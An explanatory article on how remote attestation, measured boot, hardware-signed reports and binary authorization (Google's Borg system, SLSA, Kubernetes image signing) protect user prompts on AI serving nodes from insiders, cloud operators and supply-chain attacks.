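# Remote attestation and binary authorization for AI serving systems

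## What an AI serving node has to prove, and to whom

Remote attestation is a procedure by which one computer proves to another, with a signature rooted in its own hardware, which software it has started. Binary authorization is a check that lets a program run only if its build, review and signature satisfy a policy. Both have uses well outside AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet protocols, has a reference document on remote attestation, RFC 9334. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), as the document is titled, gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a machine unless they know it is in a good state.

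Companies that run AI models for the public have combined remote attestation and binary authorization on their serving nodes, the machines that receive users' requests and run a model on them. Apple announced its version in 2024, and its *Private Cloud Compute* argued that the usual security model of cloud services was no basis for handling requests too complex for a phone. Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a similar service by November 2026.

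These companies want to protect prompts while a model is processing them. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on disk and on the network, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) points out that the prompt is readable in memory while the model works on it. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, and the processor can only do this if both are unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but so far they work only for simple jobs such as producing a digital signature, and running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Some machine therefore has to hold the prompt unencrypted, and a user who cares about privacy needs evidence about that machine.

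### The path of one request

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group at Google's request, describes what happens when a phone user makes a request that needs a model too large for the phone, such as summarising a long thread of messages. The phone opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server, which passes the request to an orchestration server. The orchestration server chooses the machine that will run the model, which uses Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The answer returns to the orchestration server, then goes through another group of servers that filter it against Google's policies before it reaches the phone.

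Each hop on this route has its own encrypted connection, so more than one machine decrypts the request. The front end decrypts what the phone sent and re-encrypts it for the orchestration server, which does the same for the model server.

Other designs decrypt only once. In the layout Miller describes, a gateway (often a reseller's server) forwards a prompt it cannot read, and a small proxy program inside the protected machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model server alongside. The gateway still handles whatever travels outside the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sketches a stricter arrangement, in which only the AI chip holds the decryption key and the software on the surrounding computer moves ciphertext it cannot read. The choice matters because a machine has to prove itself to somebody only if it decrypts the request.

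### Who might read or alter it

The smallest threat is a single administrator who abuses legitimate access to one server. An intruder who has taken over the host (the physical server and the software that manages its virtual machines) has much the same powers without legitimate access. The next threat is the cloud operator, the company that owns the hardware, which may not be the company whose service the user chose. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes this split, in which Apple now runs some of its private workloads in Google's data centres but keeps control of the software. The last threat is the service provider as a whole, which can alter its own software through its own approved procedures.

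Remote attestation helps a great deal against administrators and intruders, but much less against the provider. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes user data as accessible only to the user, and not even to Google. Anderson and colleagues give a more guarded and better account of what the system offers. They found that a rogue administrator should get no user data, even with control of the host software on any number of internal servers, but that Google as an organisation could still expose it, for instance by authorising a modified front end that sends copies elsewhere. They add that nobody can avoid this risk in practice, since whoever designs the chip can always build a leak into it.

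From July to November 2026, a team at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys to AI providers and waited for someone to use them. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, data leaked from at least three providers, and thieves tested some of the fake keys within hours. Resellers on a marketplace for AI models could also read and keep customers' prompts using only standard logging. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model hosts, then cut off three providers. One breached server belonged to a company that sells only hardware-protected inference. Miller found that the server had been running in a developer bypass mode, so the protection was not in force.

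The user needs proof from the serving node. The model's owner may also want it before sending valuable weights to somebody else's computer, and each server on the route needs it from the next one before forwarding the request.

### The cryptographic parts

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two inputs with the same hash. In this field, a **measurement** is a hash of the software and configuration a machine has loaded.

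A **digital signature** is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if the message has changed.

A **certificate** is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. In a **certificate chain**, the holder of each certificate signs the one below it, starting from a root whose public key the checking party already has.

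A **nonce** is a number used only once. The checking party sends a fresh one and requires the signed reply to include it, so a recorded old reply will fail the check.

In an **ephemeral key exchange**, the two sides agree on a secret that exists only for one connection. One side picks a random number x and sends X = g^x; the other picks y and sends Y = g^y, where g is a public value in a suitable mathematical group. Both can now compute g^(xy), the first as Y^x and the second as X^y. An eavesdropper sees X and Y but cannot feasibly compute the shared secret from them. If both sides delete x and y, nobody can later decrypt a recording of the session.

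**TLS**, the protocol that secures most web traffic, combines several of these parts. The server presents a certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key by signing a record of the handshake, and derives the session's keys from an ephemeral exchange. Someone who steals the private key can therefore impersonate the service on new connections, but does not gain the keys to sessions with the real server. TLS identifies the service at the other end but not the software running there. Google uses two protocols with comparable properties, Noise between the phone and the front end and ALTS between its own servers.

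### Protected machines

A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is an area of a computer whose memory the host's own software cannot read. "Enclave" usually means the same thing. In the usual mechanism, described in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a hardware encryption engine encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it only for computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that debugging tools do not work inside the TEE and that the TEE can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

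Early TEEs often protected one part of one program, which forced developers to split their applications. A **confidential virtual machine** protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system and applications. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are the common hardware versions. Google runs its front end in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and claims properties comparable to those of a TEE for its TPUs. The added overhead can be small. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design tested with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, adds a single-digit percentage to GPU computation time, excluding the overhead of the protected hardware itself.

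The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A smaller one has fewer places for a flaw, and Google says it has reduced its own to the essential components. For its servers in Google's data centres, Apple instead includes everything from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application, and promises to open all of it to outside inspection, because it does not want to rely on the confidential virtual machine alone to stop an attack from the host. There is a good argument for including the host's software, since leaving it out assumes that the isolation never fails. The application always belongs in the trusted computing base. In November 2026, for example, an attacker exploited a flaw in the model-serving software, which sat inside the protected area, to run malicious code on servers of the provider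 NEAR AI.

### Attester, verifier, relying party

RFC 9334 defines the parties in an attestation as roles that any machine or organisation can take on. The **attester** is the machine whose trustworthiness is in question. It produces **evidence**, a signed set of claims about itself that includes its measurements. The **verifier** applies a policy to appraise the evidence, using **reference values** (measurements of approved software) and **endorsements** (statements in which a party such as the chip's manufacturer vouches for the hardware), and produces an attestation result. The **relying party** applies its own policy to that result to decide what to do, for instance whether to send a prompt.

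Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route attestation messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier it trusts.

Google's system resembles the passport model. A front-end server is the attester, an internal Google service is the verifier, and the phone is a relying party that checks only whether the server controls a key that Google gives to machines that have passed verification. The user depends on Google's verifier as well as on the hardware. One entity can also hold two roles. In the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard the company OPAQUE published in September 2026 for releasing encrypted model weights, a key broker both checks the evidence and decides whether to release the decryption key.

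### Four questions

The word "attested" covers at least four properties, though people often use it as if it meant only one. A machine can have three of them and lack the fourth.

*Is the hardware genuine?* The chip signs its evidence with a key that the manufacturer has certified, so the verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root. The component at the bottom is the **root of trust**, and the verifier has only the manufacturer's word for it. A valid signature shows that somebody used the right key, but not that the key is still inside the chip. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) stresses this limit in its account of OPAQUE's standard.

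The measurements in the evidence show which software started, provided that each stage of the start-up measured the next before running it, a procedure called measured boot. Measured boot produces a list of hashes, and nobody can tell from a hash whether the program behind it protects prompts or copies them.

To check that the software was approved, the verifier compares its measurements with a list of reference values. Apple decides which measurements go on the list for its own servers, even those in Google's buildings, and Google decides for Private AI Compute. Binary authorization controls which builds get approved. If the provider approves a program that stores prompts, that program will pass the check.

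Besides checking that attestation evidence is valid, a client needs to check that it comes from the machine at the other end of its connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose an attacker has stolen the service's TLS key and can redirect traffic. The client connects to the attacker's machine, which reads the prompt, forwards it to the genuine protected server and returns the genuine answer. If the client accepts evidence that isn't tied to its own connection, the attacker can pass on the real server's evidence too, so the client sees a valid certificate, valid evidence and a correct answer. The remedy is **channel binding**, a cryptographic link between the evidence and the connection. Google's internal servers, for example, include their public key in the attestation report, so that only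 the attested machine can use the connection built on that key.

The word "attestation" causes some of the confusion. In software supply-chain security, it also means a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a program. That statement can help decide whether to approve the software, but it doesn't show what any machine is running now. OPAQUE's (2026) announcement of a format for runtime evidence lists hardware attestation and software provenance as separate items. RAND also uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's performance or fairness. From here on, "attestation" means only remote attestation, a machine's proof of its hardware and software state, and **provenance** means the signed build record.

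### One request accepted, one refused

Suppose a service has the same three hops as Google's and follows the general pattern of RFC 9334. When the orchestration server starts, its hardware measures the software and the server generates a fresh key pair. The verifier sends a nonce, and the hardware signs evidence containing the measurement, the nonce and the server's public key. The verifier checks the certificate chain and the signature, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the hardware's signing key and that the nonce is the one it just sent. It then matches the measurement to one of its reference values and issues a short-lived credential for the server's public key. The front end and the model server have gone through the same steps. The phone connects to the front end, checks its credential, completes an ephemeral key exchange and sends the message thread. The front end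 and the orchestration server check each other's credentials before the thread passes between them, as do the orchestration server and the model server. The summary returns along the same route.

The next day an administrator restarts the orchestration server with one added line of code that writes every prompt to a file. The chip is genuine, so the certificate chain and the signature pass, and the nonce is fresh. But the measurement matches no reference value, so the verifier issues no credential. Replaying the previous day's evidence would also fail because it contains the old nonce. When the front end tries to connect, the altered server has no valid credential to present, and the front end closes the connection before sending any of the user's data. It then looks for another orchestration server or returns an error to the phone.

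## How a machine proves which software it started

The altered orchestration server received no credential because one added line of code had changed its measurement, a hash of its software. This check works only if the machine hashes the software before running it and even an administrator with full control of the machine cannot replace the hash afterwards.

### Blocking code and recording it

A server starts in stages. Code built into the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. Under secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next one and halts if the signature is missing or comes from a key that is not on the machine's list. Measured boot instead adds the hash of each stage to a protected register and starts the stage regardless.

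Secure boot keeps bad code from running, but a remote party can't tell over the network whether a server has it switched on. It also accepts every version the key's holder ever signed, including old releases with known vulnerabilities, until somebody revokes them. Measured boot lets a machine with malware in its kernel start normally, but it records the malware's hash in the register, and a remote party can act on that. Many servers use both and record the secure-boot setting as one of the measurements.

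*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes an optional feature of AMD's confidential virtual machines that works like secure boot. The virtual machine's owner signs a block of data containing the measurement and settings they expect. AMD's firmware compares the block with what the host loaded and aborts the launch if they differ. The host can leave the block out, so the owner still has to check that the attestation report contains the hash of their signing key.

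### How a register accumulates measurements

On many servers the protected register sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend the register, by the rule

new value = H(old value || H(next component))

where H is a hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on.

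A toy hash makes the arithmetic visible. Let every hash be a number below 997, and let the register's new value be the remainder when 31 × old value + next hash is divided by 997. The machine measures a boot loader, then a configuration file, then the model-serving program. Now somebody changes one byte of the configuration file, which gives the file an unrelated hash:

| Stage | Hash | Register | Hash after the edit | Register after the edit |
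|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Configuration file | 385 | 196 | 612 | 423 |
| Serving program | 751 | 845 | 751 | 903 |

The serving program is the same in both runs, but the final value changes from 845 to 903 because each value depends on the one before it. Swapping the order of two components would also change the final value.

The toy example also shows why H has to be a cryptographic hash. An attacker whose register stands at 903 could bring it back to 845 by extending it once more with 768. AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines use SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 48-byte output, and nobody knows how to find an input that would restore an earlier register value in the same way.

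The final value alone does not show which component differed, so the machine usually also sends a log of the individual hashes. The verifier applies the same rule to the logged hashes and compares the result with the register. The log doesn't have to be protected, because an edited log will not reproduce the register's value. The first stage must be protected, since nothing runs earlier that could measure it. Google says its attestation covers the software from the first mutable code, meaning the first code that anyone could change, up to the operating system.

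A confidential virtual machine starts on a host that may be hostile, so AMD has the host's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) load the initial memory page by page while a separate security processor on the chip hashes it. Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified, as LD := Hash(LD || Page || Metadata), where LD is the launch digest and the metadata includes the type of page. If the host loads the wrong pages, or the right ones in the wrong order, the digest will be wrong.

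### What the report contains

Once the virtual machine is running, its own software (the guest) asks for a signed report. On AMD processors the hypervisor carries the request to the security processor, but it cannot read the message or alter it undetected, because the guest and the security processor have shared keys since launch. AMD calls the result an attestation report. Intel calls it a quote, and calls the virtual machine a trust domain. AMD's firmware specification and Intel's description of the quote format list the fields, of which these matter most:

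| Content | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MEASUREMENT | MRTD |
| Measurements after launch | None | RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
| Chip identity | CHIP_ID, which the host can set to zero | Platform identifier and the chip's certificate |
| Security version of the platform | Current, committed, reported and launch versions | Version at launch; TDX 1.5 adds the current one |
| Debugging allowed | One bit in POLICY | One bit in TDATTRIBUTES |
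| Data from the guest | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes |
| Configuration identifier set at launch | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes | MRCONFIGID, 48 bytes |

The security version shows how recent the platform's own firmware and microcode are. AMD has several security versions because a cloud operator can try out new firmware and revert if it causes trouble. Powell advises owners to judge the committed version, below which the machine cannot roll back, and treats the current version as information only.

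The guest can put any data in its 64-byte field, such as a hash of its public key, and the firmware does not interpret it. The chip's signature covers this data and so ties it to the measured software. The host must not be able to fill in the field. It can request a report on a guest without the guest's help, but AMD's firmware then fills the field with zeros and marks the report as coming from the host.

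### Following the signature to the manufacturer

On AMD processors the signing key is normally the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The chip derives it from a secret unique to that chip and the security versions of the boot loader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. The reported versions can never be higher than the installed ones. After the host patches the firmware and raises the reported version, the machine signs with a new key, and a verifier can stop accepting the old one.

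The verifier uses the chip's identifier and the reported version to fetch the matching certificate from an AMD server. An intermediate AMD authority signs that certificate, and AMD's root authority signs the intermediate's. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes an alternative key that the operator obtains from AMD's key service and loads into the firmware. If the operator masks the chip's key, the signature field contains only zeros and the verifier must treat the report as unsigned.

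Intel adds a step in which a small Intel program called the quoting enclave, running in a protected area of the same machine, generates an attestation key and signs quotes with it. According to Intel's developer guide, the quoting enclave also sends a report containing a hash of the new public key to a second enclave, which certifies the key. The second enclave signs with the chip's Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel's certificate authorities certify in a chain ending at Intel's root. The quote usually includes the whole chain, so the verifier works down from the root certificate to the chip's key, the attestation key, and finally the quote.

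On either platform, an attacker who extracts a private key from the hardware can sign forged reports that pass every check in the next list. A GPU in the same server signs its own evidence and has a separate certificate chain.

### The verifier's checks

Any party can verify a quote, and Intel leaves it to that party to decide which checks to perform. Two verifiers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same machine. A careful one would go in roughly this order:

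1. Follow the certificate chain to the manufacturer's root, and check that no certificate in it has expired and that the manufacturer has revoked none of them.
2. Check the signature on the report. Until this passes, the other fields are just bytes that anyone could have typed.
3. Compare the platform's security version with the lowest acceptable one.
4. Check that debugging is off and that the other launch settings match the policy.
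5. Recompute the guest's 64 bytes from the nonce and the public key, and compare.
6. Compare the launch measurement with the reference values, then replay the log and do the same for any runtime registers.

The third check rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Intel's verification library has eleven possible results, and only three of them (an invalid signature, a revoked key or platform, and an unspecified error) are final failures. Others mean, for example, that the platform lacks the latest patches, or has them but also has an unsafe hardware setting. Intel's strict policy accepts only a complete pass. The library returns a general success code whenever the quote is well formed and correctly signed, and puts the verdict in a separate variable. A programmer can easily check only the success code and so accept an out-of-date machine.

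In the fifth check, the nonce shows that the report is fresh. Neither format has a dedicated nonce field, so the guest typically hashes the nonce together with its public key and puts the result into the 64 bytes. A match does not show when the software started, because a server that has been up for three months will still produce a newly signed report about its original launch.

The verifier's own information can be stale too. Someone who controls the network could serve it a revocation list from before the manufacturer revoked a stolen key. Intel's documentation calls for the caller to have a trusted clock, or at least a fixed threshold date, and suggests rejecting any list whose serial number is lower than one the verifier has recorded. The library's function does not fail just because a list has expired, so the caller has to check for that as well.

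### Where reference values come from

The correct measurement must be computed before any machine reports one. In the process Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a tool does this at build time, when it packages the software and computes the hashes that a correct launch should produce. But if the provider alone runs the build, everyone else has to trust its claim that the hashes come from the source code they reviewed.

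A reproducible build removes that dependence, because anyone can build the same source and get the same bytes. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to building the container image (the program packaged with the files it needs) and packaging that image for the protected machine. A single embedded timestamp is enough to make two builds differ. If a team can't make its build reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or relying on a build that a third party has published and vouched for. Both are weaker, since the analysis may miss something and the third party may be wrong.

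On AMD processors, the launch measurement covers the starting state of each virtual processor as well as the software image, so the same image can give a different value on a virtual machine with more virtual processors. Some of the software may come from other companies. Intel's quote has a separate measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages trust domains, and the cloud operator often supplies the virtual machine's firmware. The verifier needs reference values for all of these.

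During an update, the list of accepted versions has to contain both the old and the new version, or some machines would fail attestation. Even after the patch is installed everywhere, an attacker can start a machine with the old, flawed software and it will pass attestation until somebody removes that version from the list.

### Identical machines, late code and hostile settings

Thousands of machines in a large service should have identical measurements, so the verifier cannot use the measurement to identify a particular machine. A dishonest host can also start a second copy of the genuine image at any time. Other fields in the attestation report help a little. Chip identifiers differ between processors, unless the operator has masked them, and AMD's firmware gives each virtual machine a report ID that stays the same for the machine's lifetime. Intel's quote has no equivalent of the report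 ID. To solve this, each machine usually puts the hash of its own public key in the 64 bytes, so that the verifier's approval does not extend to another copy of the image.

A bigger gap is that a launch measurement doesn't cover software that starts later. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Confidential AI's own version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The company wanted to release the key to a model's weights only to a server running specific code. But its launch measurement covers a whole node, including the agent that starts containers, and can't include the containers that agent starts later because they aren't known at launch. Two groups of containers running different programs on one node therefore produced the same attestation, and either could have obtained the other's secrets.

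If the software is known in advance, a verified read-only disk closes this gap. The build tool divides the disk into blocks, hashes each one, and then hashes the hashes until a single root hash remains. That root hash goes into the kernel's start-up parameters, which the launch measurement covers. Whenever the kernel reads a block, it recomputes the hashes up to the root and returns an error if they don't match. The measurement can therefore cover many gigabytes of software without the machine hashing the whole disk at boot.

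The node can use runtime registers to record software that the operator chooses later. Phala, a company that hosts applications in confidential virtual machines, uses Intel's MRTD for the operating system's initial state, RTMR0 to RTMR2 for the rest of its boot chain, and RTMR3 for a hash of the application's deployment file. AMD's report has no such registers. Powell suggests running a virtual TPM inside the guest and putting a hash of its key into REPORT_DATA, so that the chip's report authenticates the TPM, which in turn attests to the containers. Either way, some program has to hash each container before starting it, and the launch measurement has to cover that program because an unmeasured one could record one container and start another.

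The host also supplies much of a virtual machine's configuration, and some of it is not measured. For example, programs use the CPUID instruction to ask which features the processor has. The hypervisor can answer in the processor's place, and a false answer may lead the kernel to leave a protection off. AMD lets the host supply these answers in a memory page at launch. According to Linux kernel documentation, the launch measurement does not include the page's contents. The security processor checks them against its own policy, and the guest's owner can add further checks. These checks help only if the kernel uses the page at every stage of boot, and the attestation report will be the same even if an early stage asks the hypervisor directly.

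Ordinary settings are easier to handle, because the builder can put them inside the measured image. When they must vary between machines, the host can place a hash of the configuration file in HOST_DATA at launch. The guest requests a report on itself, compares the hash in the report with that of the file it received, and stops if they differ. The verifier then checks HOST_DATA against the configurations it accepts. The guest has to treat anything else from the host, including the time of day, as possibly false.

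### Debug mode and machines compromised after boot

A debug-mode machine is one that the host launched with permission to look inside. On Intel's hardware the host can then read the machine's private memory and processor state, and AMD's firmware has a command that decrypts guest memory for the hypervisor. The software is the same as in a normal launch, so the launch measurement is identical and only the debug flag in the report differs. Intel's documentation describes a trust domain with the flag set as untrusted. The host has to choose debug mode at creation and cannot quietly switch it on later, so a verifier can always detect it by reading the flag. Expected settings therefore belong in the policy alongside the expected hashes, as in Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, which lists debugging as disallowed.

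An attack on running software is much harder to detect. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the model server after boot, as happened at NEAR AI, the launch measurement stays the same because it records how the machine started. Even if the verifier sends a new nonce, the chip will sign a new report with the same good measurement.

An attacker who controls the guest's operating system can also request reports and fill in the 64 bytes with a hash of a key generated elsewhere. The verifier would then approve a key that the attacker holds on a machine outside the TEE. AMD offers a partial defence. A confidential virtual machine can have up to four privilege levels, with level 0 the most privileged, and the firmware issues reports only for the requester's own level or a less privileged one. If a small trusted component runs at level 0 and the operating system runs below it, a compromised operating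 system cannot obtain a level 0 report. This defence works only if the verifier rejects reports from other levels and the trusted component has no exploitable flaw.

Runtime registers would record a new program that the attacker started through the normal route, but not code injected into the memory of a running process, because that code never passes through the component that does the measuring. The remaining defences reduce the attacker's chances or limit how long the attack lasts. Google allows no shell (command-line) access to its nodes, even in emergencies, and by default blocks data from leaving through logs, monitoring and crash dumps. A verified read-only disk prevents the attacker from changing the installed software, so a restart brings back the measured version. Short-lived credentials help less by themselves, because the compromised machine can pass attestation again and get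 new ones. The operator has to restart the machine from a fixed image and remove the flawed image's measurement from the list of approved measurements.

The reports do preserve one piece of history about the platform underneath the guest. AMD's report includes the security version in force at launch, and Intel's library can indicate that a virtual machine started on a vulnerable version and kept running while the host installed the update. The platform is now patched, but someone may have used the old flaw to read the machine's secrets before the update. Intel advises relaunching the machine and lets the relying party decide whether it also needs new secrets.

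## Binary authorization: how code is approved to run

A verifier can check whether a machine's measurement is on its list of reference values, but people have to decide which programs go on the list. Google runs Private AI Compute on top of Binary Authorization for Borg, an older system for deciding which programs may run in its data centres. Borg is the software that starts and supervises programs across Google's servers. It launches more than 4 billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

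Google first described the system publicly in December 2019. The most detailed account is Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, which warns that the company's systems may change. Two statements from November 2025 suggest that the main design is still in place. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* lists the system among the service's foundations, and Lees and Chuvakin describe the same kind of check before deployment. Their article is weaker evidence about Borg because it switches between the internal system and a Google Cloud product of the same name.

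The system is meant to reduce insider risk, the chance that an employee acting alone, or an outsider using an employee's stolen account, runs code that reads users' data. The administrator who added one line to the orchestration server is such an insider.

### One change on its way to production

An engineer who wants to change how the orchestration server chooses a model server edits the source code in Google's central repository, and at least one other engineer must approve the edit before the repository accepts it. When Google imports an open-source change from outside the company, it checks that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but often has no comparable control over each change the outside developers made.

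A central build system, rather than the engineer, compiles the program in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds, and produces signed provenance. The provenance lists the sources and dependencies, the full build parameters and the hashes of the resulting files. The parameters matter because they can change what the program does. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book on security and reliability, gives the example of a compiler flag that lets whoever starts the build redefine names in the source code and so completely change the program's behaviour.

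Build scripts are also a danger because they can contain arbitrary commands. A malicious script could steal the key that signs provenance, or tamper with another build on the same system. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that a trusted process set up the build and sign the provenance at the end, while the scripts run in a separate environment with no access to the key.

The finished program goes into a container image. The engineer's team then sends Borg a job, which is a request that names the image and its command-line flags. Each job runs under a service identity, which other services use to decide what data the job may have. Only the employees who run a service can start jobs under its identity, but without a further check, any of them could use it to run their own program.

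At Google, a service's owners write a policy for its identity. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the code to human-readable source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. The code must also come from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed it. Changing the policy is also a code change that needs review.

Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, consults the authorization system before starting a job, even if the person submitting it has permission to do so. Borg Prime also issues the certificates that Google's services use to identify themselves over ALTS, and it grants one only if the job satisfies the policy. In its 2019 announcement, Google described this as a move from trusting an identity, and therefore everyone who controls it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code.

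Spradlin and colleagues divide the decision into three checks. The policy engine verifies the signature on the provenance, compares the hash in the provenance with the hash of the program, and then applies the policy's rules to the recorded source and build. Without the hash comparison, an attacker could attach good provenance to a bad program. With provenance, the build system needs only one signing key, and reviewers can read in the policy which repository is permitted. In a simpler design that skipped provenance and accepted any program signed with the right key, the build system would need a separate key for each source repository and would have to choose the right one every time, and it's hard to confirm that it does.

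Google's first version used a program's hash to look up its provenance in a database, which was too slow for empty files. Many different builds had produced an empty file, so the database held millions of records with the same hash, and the engine had to search them for one that passed. This took several orders of magnitude longer than the target of 100 milliseconds. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance along with the program.

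### Settings, emergencies and running jobs

The default policy also requires command-line flags and other configuration supplied at deployment to go through the same review and submission as code, so an employee can't start the approved orchestration server with a flag nobody else has seen. Services without access to sensitive data may have looser policies, or none. Google also exempts some work that does not suit human review before deployment, notably the iterative development of machine-learning code. It says other controls compensate, but doesn't describe them.

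In an emergency, an engineer can set a flag that bypasses the check. The flag also lets deployments continue if the authorization system fails. The engineer must give a justification, and the system logs it with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The logs and notifications help to catch misuse, but an insider who needs only a minute with the data will be finished before anyone reads the notification. Spradlin and colleagues add that emergency bypasses must stay rare, because reviewers who see too many will have trouble telling an attack from ordinary use.

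Google makes the stronger promise that no person can access user data in Private AI Compute, even in an emergency. Attestation supports this promise because an unreviewed emergency build would have an unlisted measurement and should receive no workload credential. The protection therefore depends largely on who can quickly add a measurement to the list, which Google's paper does not explain.

At least once a day, a separate process checks jobs that have already started against the current policies. It finds emergency deployments and jobs that complied with a policy that has since become stricter. When it finds a violation, it notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job, so an unapproved program can keep running until somebody acts. Lees and Chuvakin report that in Google's early use of binary authorization, in a mode that only reported violations, the operations team spent more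 time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically enforces the rules from the start on new projects.

### SLSA levels

Google put the main ideas of its system into an open specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"). An early draft, SLSA's *Requirements*, had a single scale of four levels and required two-person review only at the highest. Version 1.0 removed the rules about source code and kept those about builds. Version 1.2, the current version, brought source code back as a separate track (SLSA, 2025). Tracks for build environments and dependencies are still in development.

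The build levels, as SLSA's *Build* defines them, differ in how hard it is to fake provenance:

| Level | Requirement | Effort to forge the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No provenance exists |
| 1 | Provenance, possibly unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of build scripts | Exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

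An attack in May 2026 showed how much the isolation at Level 3 matters. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, an open-source JavaScript project, and their worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. They began by proposing a change to the project on GitHub, where a misconfigured workflow ran their code with the project's privileges. The code planted altered files in a cache that the official release build later used. From inside the release build, the attackers then read from memory the token that identified the build to the signing service, and used it to publish their packages.

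Every package had valid provenance naming the correct repository, workflow and build platform, so a policy requiring the expected builder would have accepted them all. Some reports said that the provenance met Build Level 3. The SLSA project says that the platform reached only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in that answer, but its Level 3 rules do explicitly forbid one build from poisoning another's cache. It also concedes that no provenance policy helps once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted build, because the provenance is accurate even though the program is malicious. Simple monitoring would have helped, since both builds that published the packages ended with a failure status.

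SLSA does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, which is the more important limit for an AI service. A provider at Build Level 3 could still produce valid provenance for a server that stores prompts.

### Image signatures in Kubernetes

Most companies don't have Borg, but many use Kubernetes, which by default will run any container image it can fetch, whoever built it. Companies usually add a check through an admission controller, a service that Kubernetes consults before it accepts a request. Spradlin and colleagues point out that each server in the cluster must also accept requests only from the control plane, the central part of Kubernetes. Otherwise an attacker can avoid the check by sending requests directly to a server.

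Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, built such a check into an admission controller it already used, as its *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes. When a team deploys an application, Kubernetes creates a Pod, a group of containers that run together, and the controller extracts the list of images from the Pod's specification. For each image, it finds a rule that matches the image's location and names the key that must have signed it. It then fetches the signature from Amazon's container registry and verifies it using Amazon's key management service. The signature also covers build metadata, such as the repository, commit, branch and build system, which Block's policies can also check. In one of Block's tests, the controller rejects an image with a valid signature because its metadata names the wrong build system.

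Block checks Pods because every kind of Kubernetes workload eventually creates them. A single deployment can start many Pods within seconds, and the whole check must finish within 10 seconds or Kubernetes rejects the Pod, except for some system workloads. The controller therefore checks a Pod's images in parallel and caches results for an hour. It also caches permanent failures, such as a missing signature, but not temporary ones, such as a network timeout.

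Storing results saves a lot of work, but it delays some security changes. If Block stopped trusting a key, the controller could keep accepting recently checked images for up to an hour. The controller also stores each result under the text of the image reference. This is safe if the reference includes the image's hash, but a tag such as "latest" can point to a different image a minute later.

### What each half lacks

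Block's check gives an AI provider's customers nothing to verify, even if the provider runs it without mistakes, because it takes place on the provider's machines. A cluster administrator could turn the check off, and an administrator who controls a single server could start a container there without going through Kubernetes. The check is still useful to the provider, since it stops many mistakes and makes it harder for most insiders to run unapproved code.

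Without an approval process, attestation can prove that a machine started an edited program, but not whether the edit is a security fix or a way of storing prompts. That depends on who approved the edit and why.

Private AI Compute connects binary authorization to remote attestation by making credentials depend on attestation. An administrator who bypasses Borg's check may be able to start a program, but no user data will reach it.

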